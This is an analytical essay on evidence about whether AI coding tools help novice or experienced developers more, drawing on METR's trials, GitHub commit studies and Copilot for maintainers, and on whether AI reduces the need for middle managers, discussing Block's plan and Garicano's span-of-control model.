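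Paradis and colleagues had predicted that AI would help senior engineers more. The estimate was in that direction but far from significant (p = 0.706). They rejected their hypothesis, yet suggested in their discussion that senior developers might gain more. Borg and colleagues later summarised the trial as finding that senior participants were faster with AI than juniors, without mentioning that the interaction between seniority and AI was not significant. Senior engineers were faster on the task, by about 15% for each step in rank, but that estimate covers people working with and without AI.

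The trial was so small that it could detect only a large difference by rank. It also included no real beginners, because participants needed at least a year at Google and proficiency in C++. Nor does experience guarantee a gain. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which reports METR's trial of early-2025 tools, found that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI.

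More recent experiments have used newer tools, though with students. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) asked 100 students to build small applications by describing them to an AI, without seeing the code. Scores on a computer science test correlated with the quality of the applications at 0.39, which means they account for about 15% of the variation in quality. Writing skill correlated with quality at 0.29. Computer science knowledge still predicted success after the researchers adjusted for general reasoning ability.

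Since the students could not read the code, their knowledge must have helped in other ways, perhaps by helping them describe what they wanted or work out why an application didn't work properly. That supports the idea that technical knowledge remains useful when AI writes all the code. The experiment shows who produced the best applications, but because every student used AI, it can't show who gained most from using it.

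*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) included a comparison group, and part of its result goes against the case that experienced developers gain more. The 54 computer science students in the study first took a quiz on web programming, then had up to 50 minutes to build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Some, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves.

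Students who had done better on the quiz built more accurate games with the chatbot, but quiz scores no longer predicted accuracy with the agent, because almost everyone did well. The agent therefore improved weaker programmers' games more. The game may have been so easy to build with the agent that stronger programmers had no room to do better. That would be less likely in a large program shaped by years of decisions.

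The students answered questions about their own code while seeing only short extracts of it. Those who had used the agent scored much lower overall, and in both groups the students with better quiz results understood their code better. All the students then had 20 minutes to add features using only the chatbot. Those who had used the agent did slightly better on average, but only because they started with more accurate games. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse.

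## Why the studies disagree about who gains more

The Microsoft trial seemed to favour newcomers and the Cursor data seemed to favour veterans, but both could be right because the two studies have little in common. Cui and colleagues counted the pull requests of autocomplete users, while Sarkar recorded how often developers accepted an agent's code. The studies differ in how they measure a gain, which tool they test, how they define experience, and which developers they sample. Any of these differences can change who seems to gain more.

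### Percentage and absolute gains

Demirer and colleagues show most clearly how much the answer depends on the measure, because they study all three kinds of tool in much the same way. They date each developer's adoption from Microsoft's records of Copilot use or from traces on GitHub, such as the instruction file that Claude Code reads when a conversation starts. To account for people who adopt a tool just as they get busy, they require each adopter's match to have made a pull request on the corresponding date a year earlier.

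The researchers then compare growth rather than raw output. In simplified form, the calculation for each week and each pair is:

effect = (adopter's commits ÷ adopter's earlier weekly average) − (match's commits ÷ match's earlier weekly average)

The earlier average covers the eleven weeks before adoption. Suppose an adopter goes from 2 commits a week to 5, while her match goes from 2 to 2.4. Her output is 2.5 times its earlier level and her match's is 1.2 times, so the effect is the difference, 1.3, or 130%. The researchers average this figure over all pairs. They rely mainly on weeks 21 to 30, after the first burst of experimenting.

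By then, autocomplete had raised commits by 36% and interactive agents by 109%. Autonomous agents added commits of their own equal to 34% of a developer's earlier output. The table below splits developers into four equal groups by their earlier activity. Each cell gives the group's average weekly commits before adoption, followed by the rise.

| Earlier activity | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
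|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | 0.9, +85% | 0.4, +217% | 0.3, +105% |
| Second quarter | 3.3, +26% | 1.5, +113% | 1.4, +35% |
| Third quarter | 7.8, +21% | 4.2, +79% | 4.0, +17% |
| Most active quarter | 24.4, +21% | 20.7, +62% | 20.2, +7% |

In percentage terms, the least active developers gain most from every kind of tool, but with interactive agents the most active developers add more commits. The least active quarter goes from 0.4 commits a week to about 1.3, a 217% rise, while the most active quarter goes from 20.7 to about 33.5, a 62% rise. The ratio between the two groups falls from about 52 to about 26, but the gap grows from about 20 commits a week to about 32. People can therefore cite the same data to argue either that AI helps weaker developers catch up, using the ratio, or that it helps strong developers pull away, using the gap.

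This arithmetic is only illustrative, because the published percentages average the changes of individual developers and don't measure the change in a group's average output. Demirer and colleagues give the example of two developers, one who goes from 1 commit to 2 and another who goes from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises only 11%, from 101 to 112. (The paper gives this second figure as 5%, apparently because it divides the average gain of 5.5 commits by the pair's combined output.) The same rough arithmetic, applied to the four quarters in the table, suggests that interactive agents raised total commits by about 70%, compared with 109% for the average developer. By this estimate, more than two-thirds of the extra commits came from the most active quarter.

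The better measure depends on the question. A company with one agent licence to assign wants to know who would add more work, while a beginner trying to catch up with colleagues cares about the ratio. Neither measure shows how valuable the work is. A commit may fix a typo or complete a month of design work, and much of the gain in commits disappears before release.

Low activity also doesn't mean inexperience. Demirer and colleagues see only public repositories, so a veteran who writes private code for a bank all week and fixes an open-source library once a month falls into the least active quarter. Complete beginners are largely missing, because the study includes only people who had made commits at least eleven weeks before adopting the tool and drops anyone who made none in the weeks used to calculate the earlier average. The percentages for the least active quarter are therefore weak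 evidence about people who learned to program with an agent.

Those percentages are also based on very few commits. An average of 0.4 commits a week is four or five commits in eleven weeks, so two more or fewer would change the baseline considerably. Demirer and colleagues recalculated the overall effect with a 52-week baseline and found that the bias from using the shorter one was very small. They also sorted each pair by the average of both developers' earlier output. If they had sorted by the adopter's output alone, the bottom quarter would have included people who were having a quiet spell, and their return to normal would have looked like a benefit of AI.

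The researchers also applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, were more active only briefly, while people who started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, were still making 23% more commits after 21 to 30 weeks. Docker itself may make developers more productive, so the researchers treat 23% as the most that a busy spell could add to their estimates. That is far below the 109% for interactive agents. But the 23% is an average across all Docker adopters, and a busy spell would add proportionally more for someone who normally makes one commit a fortnight, so AI may not account for all of the least active quarter's lead.

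### From autocomplete to agents

Sarkar found that less experienced workers accepted autocomplete suggestions at a higher rate, while more experienced workers accepted the output of Cursor's agent at a higher rate. This suggests that agents reversed the pattern, but Demirer and colleagues find no reversal.

The two findings are compatible because a developer can be experienced in Sarkar's data and inactive in the other study's. Ines, the banking programmer with fifteen years of Java, would count as highly experienced by years of work, but if she makes one public commit a fortnight, she would also be in the least active quarter on GitHub. If an agent doubled her commits and wrote code that she nearly always accepted, her case would fit both findings.

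At first sight, agents seem to have widened the gap by which less active developers gain more than active ones. With autocomplete, the least active quarter's output multiplied by 1.85 and the most active quarter's by 1.21, a ratio of about 1.5 between the two multipliers. With interactive agents, the multipliers were 3.17 and 1.62, a ratio of about 2.

However, autocomplete adopters were more active before adoption, averaging about 18 commits a week to agent adopters' 6, partly because the researchers required every autocomplete adopter to have made a pull request in the week of adoption. The least active autocomplete users, at 0.9 commits a week, fall between the two least active quarters of agent users. Output in those two quarters grew about 2.0 and 1.3 times as much as in the most active quarter, a range that includes the autocomplete figure of 1.5. Among developers who started out similarly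 active, the move to agents seems to have raised everyone's output without clearly changing who gained proportionally more.

The results for individual products complicate this. Commits rose by 199% among people who adopted Claude Code, 94% among those who adopted OpenAI's Codex and 43% among those who used Copilot's interactive agent. Demirer and colleagues suggest that because people use Claude Code mainly by typing commands in a terminal, it may have attracted more sophisticated programmers, who would benefit more from any tool. If so, skill increases the gain from agents, as Sarkar's results also suggest. But Claude Code may simply have been the better product, and Demirer and colleagues cannot separate the two explanations.

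The gains from coding agents also depend on which tools developers used before. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, followed open-source projects before and after they adopted coding agents. They found large gains only in projects with no sign of earlier AI tool use. Teams that already had an AI assistant in their code editor had less left to gain.

The same could be true of individuals. At Microsoft, newer developers were more likely to take up autocomplete, so their normal output would already include some of the gain from AI when agents arrived. Veterans who had ignored autocomplete would have no such gain yet, so they could gain more from an agent even if they were no better at using it. In a study of agents alone, this would look like an effect of experience. Agarwal and colleagues studied whole projects, so their results cannot show whether this happened.

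People may also use the same tool for different purposes. Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, cite a survey of 3,380 developers in which experience did not predict whether people used AI but did predict how they saw it. Experienced developers were more likely to regard AI as a junior colleague or a content generator, while less experienced ones mainly saw it as a teacher. In the invoicing example, the senior developer might use an agent to produce an export he has already designed, while the junior developer asks it how such exports usually work. His gain would show up in this week's commits, but some of hers might not appear until she next builds an export.

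### Experience of what

Experience with AI can matter separately from experience with software. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), engineers at a company tried a coding agent on robotics tasks on two days. Their solutions were generally worse with the agent than without AI, and the researchers cite the engineers' inexperience with agents as a major factor. By the second day, the gap had narrowed for code quality and readability but had mostly persisted for whether the code did what the task required. Only one task, generating a trajectory matrix, went at least as well with the agent on both days.

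People who know their field well can therefore be beginners with the tool. Their experience will look like a handicap if a study covers their first week with an agent, but it may look like an advantage a year later. Two days is too short to show how much practice would have narrowed the gap, and the engineers may also have been getting used to the tasks.

Knowledge of the problem is yet another kind of experience. Researchers studying Anthropic's Claude Code users could conclude that experience hardly matters if they grouped people by occupation, or that it matters a great deal if they grouped the same people by expertise.

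Years of programming are also hard to separate from having learned to program before AI. Mali and colleagues asked 48 people to rate 26 activities and experiences, such as using a debugger or losing track of time, once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. People with at least five years of programming reported bigger differences between the two than the 14 people with less experience. Of those 14, 12 had programmed without AI for two years or less. Some of them may have reported smaller differences because they had little experience of programming without AI to compare with.

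A bigger difference doesn't necessarily mean a bigger gain, because respondents reported less deep focus and less control over the design of their code as well as less searching through documentation. The average differences were small for writing, restructuring and fixing code, the activities closest to what commits measure. The survey helps explain why experienced developers may have stronger feelings about AI, but it doesn't measure whether they get more done.

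### METR's trials and the missing developers

METR's first trial showed how unreliable such impressions can be. Between February and June 2025, Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers, most with over a decade of experience, to do 246 real tasks on open-source projects. The developers had contributed to these projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. After a developer described a task, the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI on it. Because the tasks were defined in advance, developers using AI couldn't improve the results just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since replaced.

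Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and even after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, many of which were specific to these developers and projects, and evidence against six. The evidence on the other nine was unclear.

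Some writers have used this result to argue that AI helps novices more than experts. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) compares it with the gains in the trials at Microsoft, Accenture and the unnamed manufacturer, and concludes that gains concentrate on well-defined tasks and among people who know less about the project. That may be true, but the comparison cannot establish it, because METR's trial included no novices, tested newer tools and measured time per task instead of pull requests. A novice working in the same large projects might have lost even more time with AI, because she would have been worse at spotting code that did not fit.

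METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, when agents were spreading, and published the results the following February. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR expresses the effect as a change in time:

change = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A negative number therefore means that AI saved time, although METR's phrase "a speedup of −18%" is easy to misread as a slowdown. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, so they could finish about 22% more tasks in the same hours. The interval for that estimate runs from 38% less time to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out AI having made no difference.

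The figures probably understate the savings. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her two hours without AI. AI cuts three of them to half an hour each and makes no difference to the other seven, so her total falls from 20 hours to 15.5, a saving of 22.5%. If she keeps those three tasks out of the trial because she doesn't want to do them without AI, the trial will show no time saved.

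The tasks that developers did submit also caused problems. Some developers were less likely to finish a task after learning they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent ran and struggled to say how long each task had taken. If a developer starts an agent, spends 40 minutes on another task and then checks the result for 10, her time on the first task could be counted as 10 minutes or 50.

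METR says AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states more confidently that the new data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration". That claim must rest partly on what participants told METR and on the likely direction of the bias, because the estimates alone cannot rule out zero speedup.

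The difference between 18% and 4% does not show an effect of experience. The participants overall had a median of ten years' experience, and the new recruits came from more varied projects, some smaller and less mature. The new recruits' interval also lies entirely inside the returning developers' interval. Neither of METR's trials included novices, so neither can show whether novices or experienced developers gain more.

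METR's second trial lost developers who liked AI too much to work without it, whereas studies based on records of AI use lose those who tried a tool and gave up. If half the novices who try an agent get stuck and stop within a week, while nearly all the veterans carry on, a study of regular users would compare the most successful novices with typical veterans and make novices' gains look too large. At Microsoft, by contrast, long-tenure developers were more likely to stop using Copilot, though Cui and colleagues still counted those who stopped as users. So the size and even the direction of this bias can vary between studies.

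METR is considering several changes, including setting the tasks itself, running shorter and better-paid experiments, and assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Assigning developers this way would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but would probably drive away more of those who refuse to work without AI. None of these changes would settle who gains more unless METR also recruited novices. The one-day experiment that Bennett and colleagues registered comes closer to settling it because it measures several kinds of experience in the same people, but a single day will favour those who already know how to use the tools.

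### How long an advantage may last

Even a perfect comparison would apply only to the tools it tested. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Their gain in commits fell back, held steady through the summer and autumn of 2025, and rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November. Autocomplete users in 2022, whose tool kept the same model throughout, showed no such rise, so the increase seems to come more from better models than from practice. If one new model can change the average gain that much, it could also change who gains most.

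In METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested publicly available models on skills that matter for AI research, many of which are also software skills. The length of task that a model completes half the time, which METR calls its time horizon, has been doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software-based tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time.

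The models are weaker where the work calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its own researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that companies train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but is much harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to confirm.

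This suggests that some advantages of experience will last longer than others. Models are improving fastest in the kind of work where a senior developer catches errors that automatic tests could also catch. In Anthropic's data, the share of Claude Code sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months. If fewer sessions need rescuing, experts' skill at rescuing them will matter less. It is harder to train models to recognize that customers don't need an invoice export, or that a design will cause problems when the company expands abroad, because those judgments are harder to check.

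The evidence for a lasting advantage in judgement is still limited. Designing AI tests and scoring philosophical arguments are very different from deciding what an invoicing program should do, and Kinniment and colleagues also found models improving on tasks that are hard to score. On the other hand, the time horizon may understate how much people are needed. If a model completes a 27-hour task only half the time, someone has to identify the failures. Where no test can do that, an experienced developer may be the only person who can.

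If models learn to supply that judgement, novices could again make the larger percentage gains. Suppose one sentence were enough for an agent to build the invoice export, including the checks that only the senior developer thought of. Both developers would finish in the same few minutes, and the junior developer would have saved more time because the task used to take her longer. Experience would no longer matter for that task, though it could still help in choosing the next one.

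## The case that AI reduces the need for managers

A junior developer who needs to know how the invoicing program handles refunds usually has to ask someone, often her manager or a senior colleague. If she can get the answer from an AI tool, nobody else has to stop work. If executives can also use software to find out which features are late and why, her manager no longer has to collect that information from the team and pass it up. The case for fewer managers generalises from such examples: managers exist largely to pass on information and answer questions, AI can do both more cheaply, so companies that use it will need fewer managers.

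AI could reduce the need for managers without doing everything a manager does. If coordination fills half of every manager's week and AI takes it over, five managers might cover the remaining work of ten. But this works only if a company can combine the remaining halves of two jobs into one. A manager who knows eight people well enough to judge and develop them may not be able to do the same for sixteen. AI would also have to remove more coordination work than it creates.

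### Jack Dorsey's plan for Block

In *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha argue that a company can do without middle managers altogether. Dorsey runs Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, and Botha is an adviser at the venture capital firm Sequoia. Sequoia published the essay in spring 2026, a few weeks after Block cut its staff by 40%, as Munis (2026) reported in Fortune.

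Dorsey and Botha begin with the Roman army. Eight soldiers shared a tent under one leader, ten of these groups made a century under a centurion, and so on up to a legion of about 5,000. Commanders at each level gathered information from below and relayed decisions from above. They call this structure an "information routing protocol" and say it was needed because one leader can manage only about three to eight people, though a centurion had ten groups under him. This limit means a large organisation needs many layers, and each extra layer slows information down.

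Companies have tried to escape this trade-off before. Zappos abolished management titles, Valve worked without a formal hierarchy, and Spotify organised its staff into small mixed teams. Dorsey and Botha say none of these experiments solved the problem, because nothing else could route information as well as a hierarchy, but they believe AI now can.

Block's staff work remotely, so most of their decisions, discussions, designs and code are already recorded digitally. Dorsey and Botha want AI to turn these records into a "company world model", a constantly updated picture of what people are building, what is holding them up and where resources are going. A second model would represent customers, using the payments that Block processes for both buyers and sellers. Software would then combine Block's existing services to meet needs it detects. For example, it might predict a restaurant's seasonal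 cash shortage and offer a short loan before the owner looks for one. If Block lacked a service needed for a solution, that service would be added to the list of things to build.

Under the plan, software would pass on information and also make many of the decisions about what to build next, which is part of setting direction. People would still handle ethical decisions, unfamiliar situations and choices where a mistake could ruin the company.

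Dorsey and Botha write that "there is no need for a permanent middle management layer" at Block. Employees would have one of three roles. Individual contributors build and run a particular part of the system. "Directly responsible individuals" take charge of a problem, such as merchants leaving Square, for perhaps 90 days, and can draw on other teams' resources to solve it. "Player-coaches" still write code or design products but also help the people around them develop.

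Much of management remains under these new titles. Someone who can take resources from three teams for 90 days temporarily has a manager's authority, and a player-coach does a manager's teaching. The plan would remove a managerial role but spread managerial skill among more people. It would save money only if those people spent less time managing than the managers they replaced.

The essay offers history and a design but no measurements. Dorsey and Botha say that Block is in the "early stages" and that parts of the plan "will likely break before they work". Another possible explanation for the failures at Zappos and Valve is that managers were doing something useful besides routing information. The plan also depends on conditions that many companies don't meet. A disagreement that two engineers settle over lunch leaves no record for the model to use, and few firms see both sides of millions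 of payments.

Block has since released some of the tools that such a company might use. In July 2026 it launched Buzz, an open-source workspace that employees share with AI agents and that logs each agent's actions under that agent's own identity, according to PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026). Faye (2026), in *Block Builderlab Launch Event 2026*, describes a November event where Block presented agents as named teammates whose work people can audit. Such logs could supply data for a company world model, but they aren't evidence that Block runs well without middle managers.

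### What limits the number of people a manager can help

Dorsey and Botha treat the span of control as almost a law of human nature. Garicano's 2000 model instead explains it by how often workers need help and how long helping them takes, so it can show what AI might change.

Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) set out a simple version of the argument in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*. In their model, a firm should teach its workers to handle one more type of problem whenever the learning costs less than the managers' time that workers would otherwise take up by asking for help. The saving is greatest for problems that come up often, so workers handle the routine ones and pass the exceptions to managers.

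A manager's span then depends on how much help each worker needs:

span of control = manager's time ÷ (problems per worker × share passed up × time per question)

Suppose a manager has 32 hours a week for questions. Each developer meets 40 problems a week and takes 20% of them to the manager, who spends half an hour on each. A developer then needs 40 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 4 hours of help a week, so the manager can support eight developers. The table shows what happens if AI changes these figures.

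| Situation | Problems per developer | Share passed up | Time per question | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 20% | 30 minutes | 8 |
| AI answers half the questions | 40 | 10% | 30 minutes | 16 |
| AI also doubles the problems each developer meets | 80 | 10% | 30 minutes | 8 |
| AI answers only the easier half of the questions | 40 | 10% | 60 minutes | 8 |

If AI answers half the questions, one manager can support twice as many developers. But if AI also lets each developer take on twice as much work, the number of questions and the span both return to their old levels. The span can also stay at eight if AI answers the quick questions and leaves the slow ones. That is plausible because AI can more easily answer a question about date formats than one about whether to break a promise to a customer.

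A wider span can also remove whole layers. A company with 4,096 developers and a span of eight at every level needs 585 managers in four layers. With a span of 16, it needs 273 in three layers. Dorsey and Botha have this kind of saving in mind, although their plan removes the middle layers entirely.

However, the span alone doesn't determine how many managers a company needs. A company with 240 developers and a span of eight has 30 first-level managers. In the table's third case, the span is still eight, but each developer handles twice as many problems. If the amount of work stays the same, the company needs only 120 developers and 15 managers, but if the work doubles, it still needs all 240 developers and 30 managers. Whether AI reduces the number of managers therefore depends partly on how much more software the company wants.

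The "managers" in Garicano's model are simply people who solve problems that others can't. On a software team, that person is often a senior developer with no direct reports. If AI answers juniors' technical questions, it may save her time without much changing the engineering manager's workload. A company that followed the model literally might conclude that it needs fewer experts to answer questions but still needs someone to set priorities and decide on pay.

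### Cheaper knowledge and cheaper communication

Information technology can make it easier for people to find answers themselves, or easier for them to ask someone else. Bloom and colleagues argue that the two have opposite effects on who makes decisions. They give the example of nurses, who can now diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor, because medical knowledge is easier to look up. Ambassadors, by contrast, once decided matters of war and peace because messages home took so long, but they lost that power as communication improved.

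In the model, when knowledge is easier to acquire, workers solve more problems themselves, which widens the manager's span. When communication is easier, workers learn less and ask more, so managers make more of the decisions. The span could then widen or narrow, because there are more questions but each takes less time. If the time per question in the example fell from 30 minutes to 15 and the share of problems passed up rose from 20% to 40%, the span would still be eight.

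Bloom and colleagues tested these predictions with data on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006 interviewers asked plant managers how many people reported to them and which decisions they and their workers could make. The researchers matched the answers with records of three technologies. Two make knowledge easier to acquire: company-wide databases that track orders, stock and finances, and software that helps production workers with design and machining. The third, private networks linking a company's sites, makes communication easier.

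The results mostly fitted the theory. Plant managers had more freedom from headquarters in firms that used company-wide databases, and less in firms that had internal networks. Design and machining software was associated with more freedom for workers and wider spans of control for plant managers. Internal networks had no statistically significant link with either workers' freedom or managers' spans of control.

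The opposite effects of databases and networks help rule out other explanations. If these technologies mattered mainly because they helped plants coordinate with one another, both should have given plant managers more freedom. If they mattered mainly because they let headquarters see what plants were doing, both should have given plant managers less freedom.

This evidence supports the theory as a whole better than it supports the claim that firms need fewer managers. Bloom and colleagues could test whether databases caused the change in plant managers' freedom, because firms nearer the German headquarters of SAP, the leading database supplier, were more likely to adopt databases. They had no similar test for the design software, so the result on spans remains a correlation. They also calculate that a 60% increase in use of the software would go with spans only 0.4% wider, partly because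 few plants used it to begin with.

AI could work as either kind of technology. A coding assistant that explains an unfamiliar library makes knowledge easier to acquire. A tool that summarises every team's progress for an executive makes communication easier, and could lead her to make decisions she once left to others. Block's company world model would do both. Dorsey and Botha expect it to give front-line staff the context to act on their own, but it would also give executives a much clearer view of what those staff are doing. Middle managers could disappear either way, but a company that removed them by moving decisions to the top would be very different from the one the essay describes.

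AI can also do the work itself, which Bloom and colleagues treat as a separate case. If a machine takes over a worker's most routine tasks, the worker has less to do but takes as many problems to her manager as before. In the example, suppose a developer has 40 problems a week and an agent handles 20 that she could have solved herself. She still takes eight to her manager. If she fills the time saved with another 40 problems of the same mix, she takes 16, and the manager can support only four developers. An agent that writes routine code could therefore increase the number of managers per developer, even though a tool that answers questions would reduce it. Economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs have since extended the theory to AI that can fill either role.

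### Free Copilot for open-source maintainers

The most direct evidence that AI reduces coordination comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who studied maintainers of popular open-source projects. Much like managers, maintainers have less time to write code themselves as their projects become more successful, because more users report faults, ask for features and send in code.

GitHub gave free access to Copilot, which otherwise cost $10 a month, to maintainers of its highest-ranked projects. It kept the ranking formula and the cut-off secret, so maintainers couldn't easily manipulate their position. Hoffmann and colleagues tracked the weekly activity of 187,489 developers from July 2022 to July 2024. Their main results cover the first year and about 5,500 maintainers ranked within 100 places of the cut-off. The researchers excluded anyone who had used Copilot during its earlier free trial.

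They sorted each developer's public actions on GitHub into groups. Coding includes saving commits to a project, opening pull requests and starting new projects. Project management includes assigning and labelling issues, asking others for reviews and reviewing their pull requests. Economic theory doesn't predict whether easier coding reduces project management. People might code more and manage less, or the extra code might create more to manage.

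Eligibility for free Copilot lowered project management's share of maintainers' actions by 10.0 percentage points, from 40.2% among those just outside the programme. That is a relative fall of 24.9%, so the two figures people quote describe the same result. Coding's share rose by 5.4 points from 43.4%, a relative increase of 12.4%. Summaries of the study often confuse percentage points with percentages. Hoffmann and colleagues, in a research brief for MIT, and Harvard Business Review's *How AI Is Redefining Managerial Roles* (2025) both give the drop in project management as 10% rather than 10 points. Eastwood, in *Generative AI changes how employees spend their time*, gives the correct percentages but describes them as changes in time. The study measured actions, so labelling an issue in two seconds counted the same as a review that took an hour.

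Coding's share of activity rose by only about half as much as project management's share fell. Most of the difference went to "starring", which means clicking a button to bookmark a project or show approval of it. A maintainer who stars many projects lowers the share of her actions that count as project management without doing any less of it. But the number of project-management actions also fell, so starring explains only part of the drop in share.

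### Working alone and exploring

One of the two reasons Hoffmann and colleagues give for the shift is that maintainers with free access worked more on their own. They saved more code directly to projects and opened slightly fewer pull requests. They asked for fewer reviews, assigned fewer issues and reviewed less of other people's code, though they closed more issues and merged more changes. They also worked in projects with 79% fewer collaborators, or 49% fewer after the researchers adjusted for differences such as account age and number of followers.

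The other reason is that eligible maintainers explored more. They became involved in about 15 more projects that were new to them, returned less to old ones, and worked with about a fifth more programming languages.

The fall in coordination is harder to interpret when developers also explore new projects. Suppose the maintainer of a large accounting library starts three small projects of her own. She has fewer people to coordinate with on these, so project management becomes a smaller share of her work, but the library's users still report faults and send in code. Another maintainer may be dealing with them, or nobody may be. Hoffmann and colleagues followed people rather than projects, so their results don't show whether there was less coordination to do or whether it was left to others.

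The effects were larger for maintainers whom the researchers classed as having lower ability. The researchers used four indirect measures of ability and split the maintainers at the middle of each.

| Lower half and upper half by | Change in coding share (points) | Change in project-management share (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Age of GitHub account | +11.2 and +2.5 | −16.0 and −6.7 |
| Followers | +9.8 and +4.3 | −15.4 and −6.1 |
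| GitHub achievement badges | +8.2 and +4.6 | −14.9 and −8.4 |
| Largest share of any project's commits | +6.1 and +2.1 | −14.2 and −5.4 |

None of these measures tests skill, and the lower halves contain few beginners because everyone in the comparison maintained a fairly prominent project. Still, the pattern fits Garicano's model. People who know less have more to ask, so a tool that answers questions should reduce their need for other people's help the most. The pattern also connects the argument about managers with the one about novices. The more AI helps people by supplying knowledge they lack, the stronger the case that fewer people are needed to answer their questions.

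### How much of the change came from Copilot

The fall in project management looks too large for the number of people who used Copilot. Among maintainers just outside the programme, 10% used it at least once during the year, and eligibility raised that share by about six points. If all of the roughly 16% of eligible maintainers who tried Copilot had given up project management completely, from a typical starting share of 40%, the average would have fallen by about 6.5 points, not 10. Copilot users may also have changed their colleagues' work, since people on the same project often qualified together. But that effect would have to be very strong to explain the rest of the fall, especially as few users gave up project management completely.

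Another of the researchers' calculations gives a much smaller effect. It compares how much the groups on either side of the cut-off changed from the year before, rather than comparing them only after the programme began. With this method, project management falls by only 1.1 points and coding rises by 0.4. The method removes lasting differences between the groups, so much of the 10-point gap may reflect differences that existed before anyone had free access. Hoffmann and colleagues present the smaller estimates as confirming their result, but the estimates confirm only its direction, not its size.

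The main estimate also falls to 5.1 points when the researchers use one of the standard methods for choosing how close to the cut-off people must be to be included. The effect peaked in the third quarter, when project management was down by 27%, then faded and settled at about 8% towards the end of the two years. GitHub rechecked eligibility after a year, so some maintainers may have lost their free access by then.

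The data also omit work outside public projects, and 45.5% of Copilot use took place in weeks when the developer did nothing in public on GitHub. Hoffmann and colleagues infer that the true effect is probably larger than they could measure. It could also be smaller, if maintainers moved some of their coordination to private projects or email.

### From maintainers to managers

Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that generative AI has "the potential to flatten organizational hierarchies". They also speculate that managers who stopped coding when they were promoted could return to it. According to the Harvard Business Review article, the researchers expect firms to employ fewer middle managers, but not to eliminate them. Hoffmann told the magazine that people can now work things out "without the need for that extra layer of management".

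The maintainers in the study were developers who did their own coordination alongside their coding, not a separate layer of managers. They were often volunteers and could stop whenever they liked. A company's developers can't drop the invoicing program just to start something new, and even if they ask fewer questions, their manager still has to decide which features matter and who works on them. If developers do less coordination themselves, managers could even have to do more.

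In the study, the project-management share fell by 9.5 points among maintainers who used a company email address for their code, and by 11.8 points among the others. Employees therefore seem to have responded much as volunteers did. But these are still public projects, and the figures don't measure whether anyone's manager had less to do.

Copilot was also just an autocomplete tool at the time, so it couldn't assign work or report on a team's progress. Today's agents can do much more of what Dorsey and Botha describe, so a study of older tools may understate how much coordination AI can replace. But agents also open their own pull requests, which someone has to review.

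Frank Nagle, one of the researchers, is less sure that working alone is an improvement. He told Eastwood that the study showed a "retreat away from teamwork", and that companies lose valuable human contact when nobody asks colleagues for advice. Answering a question can take half an hour of a senior developer's time and still be worthwhile if it reveals that two teams are building the same export. Garicano's model includes the time she spends answering but omits the benefit of discovering duplicated work.

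Even where AI frees managers' time, companies may not employ fewer of them. Edwige Sacco, who leads workforce innovation at the consulting firm KPMG, told Harvard Business Review that associates now finish in three hours some research that used to take five. Her best associates use the saved time to do work that middle managers used to do. The managers now spend less time learning and teaching the firm's methods and more time talking to clients.

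## The case that AI makes managerial and leadership skills more valuable

In *When You Work with AI, You're a Middle Manager*, Ozar (2026), who ran a hotel before moving into technology, draws on that experience to compare directing AI with managing people. He tells technical staff who now direct AI all day, "You're a manager now."

Three things must be true for the comparison to mean that managerial skill is becoming more valuable. Working with agents must consist largely of setting goals, delegating, checking and correcting. The people who do these things well with agents must be the same people who do them well with staff. And those people must gain more from AI than others do.

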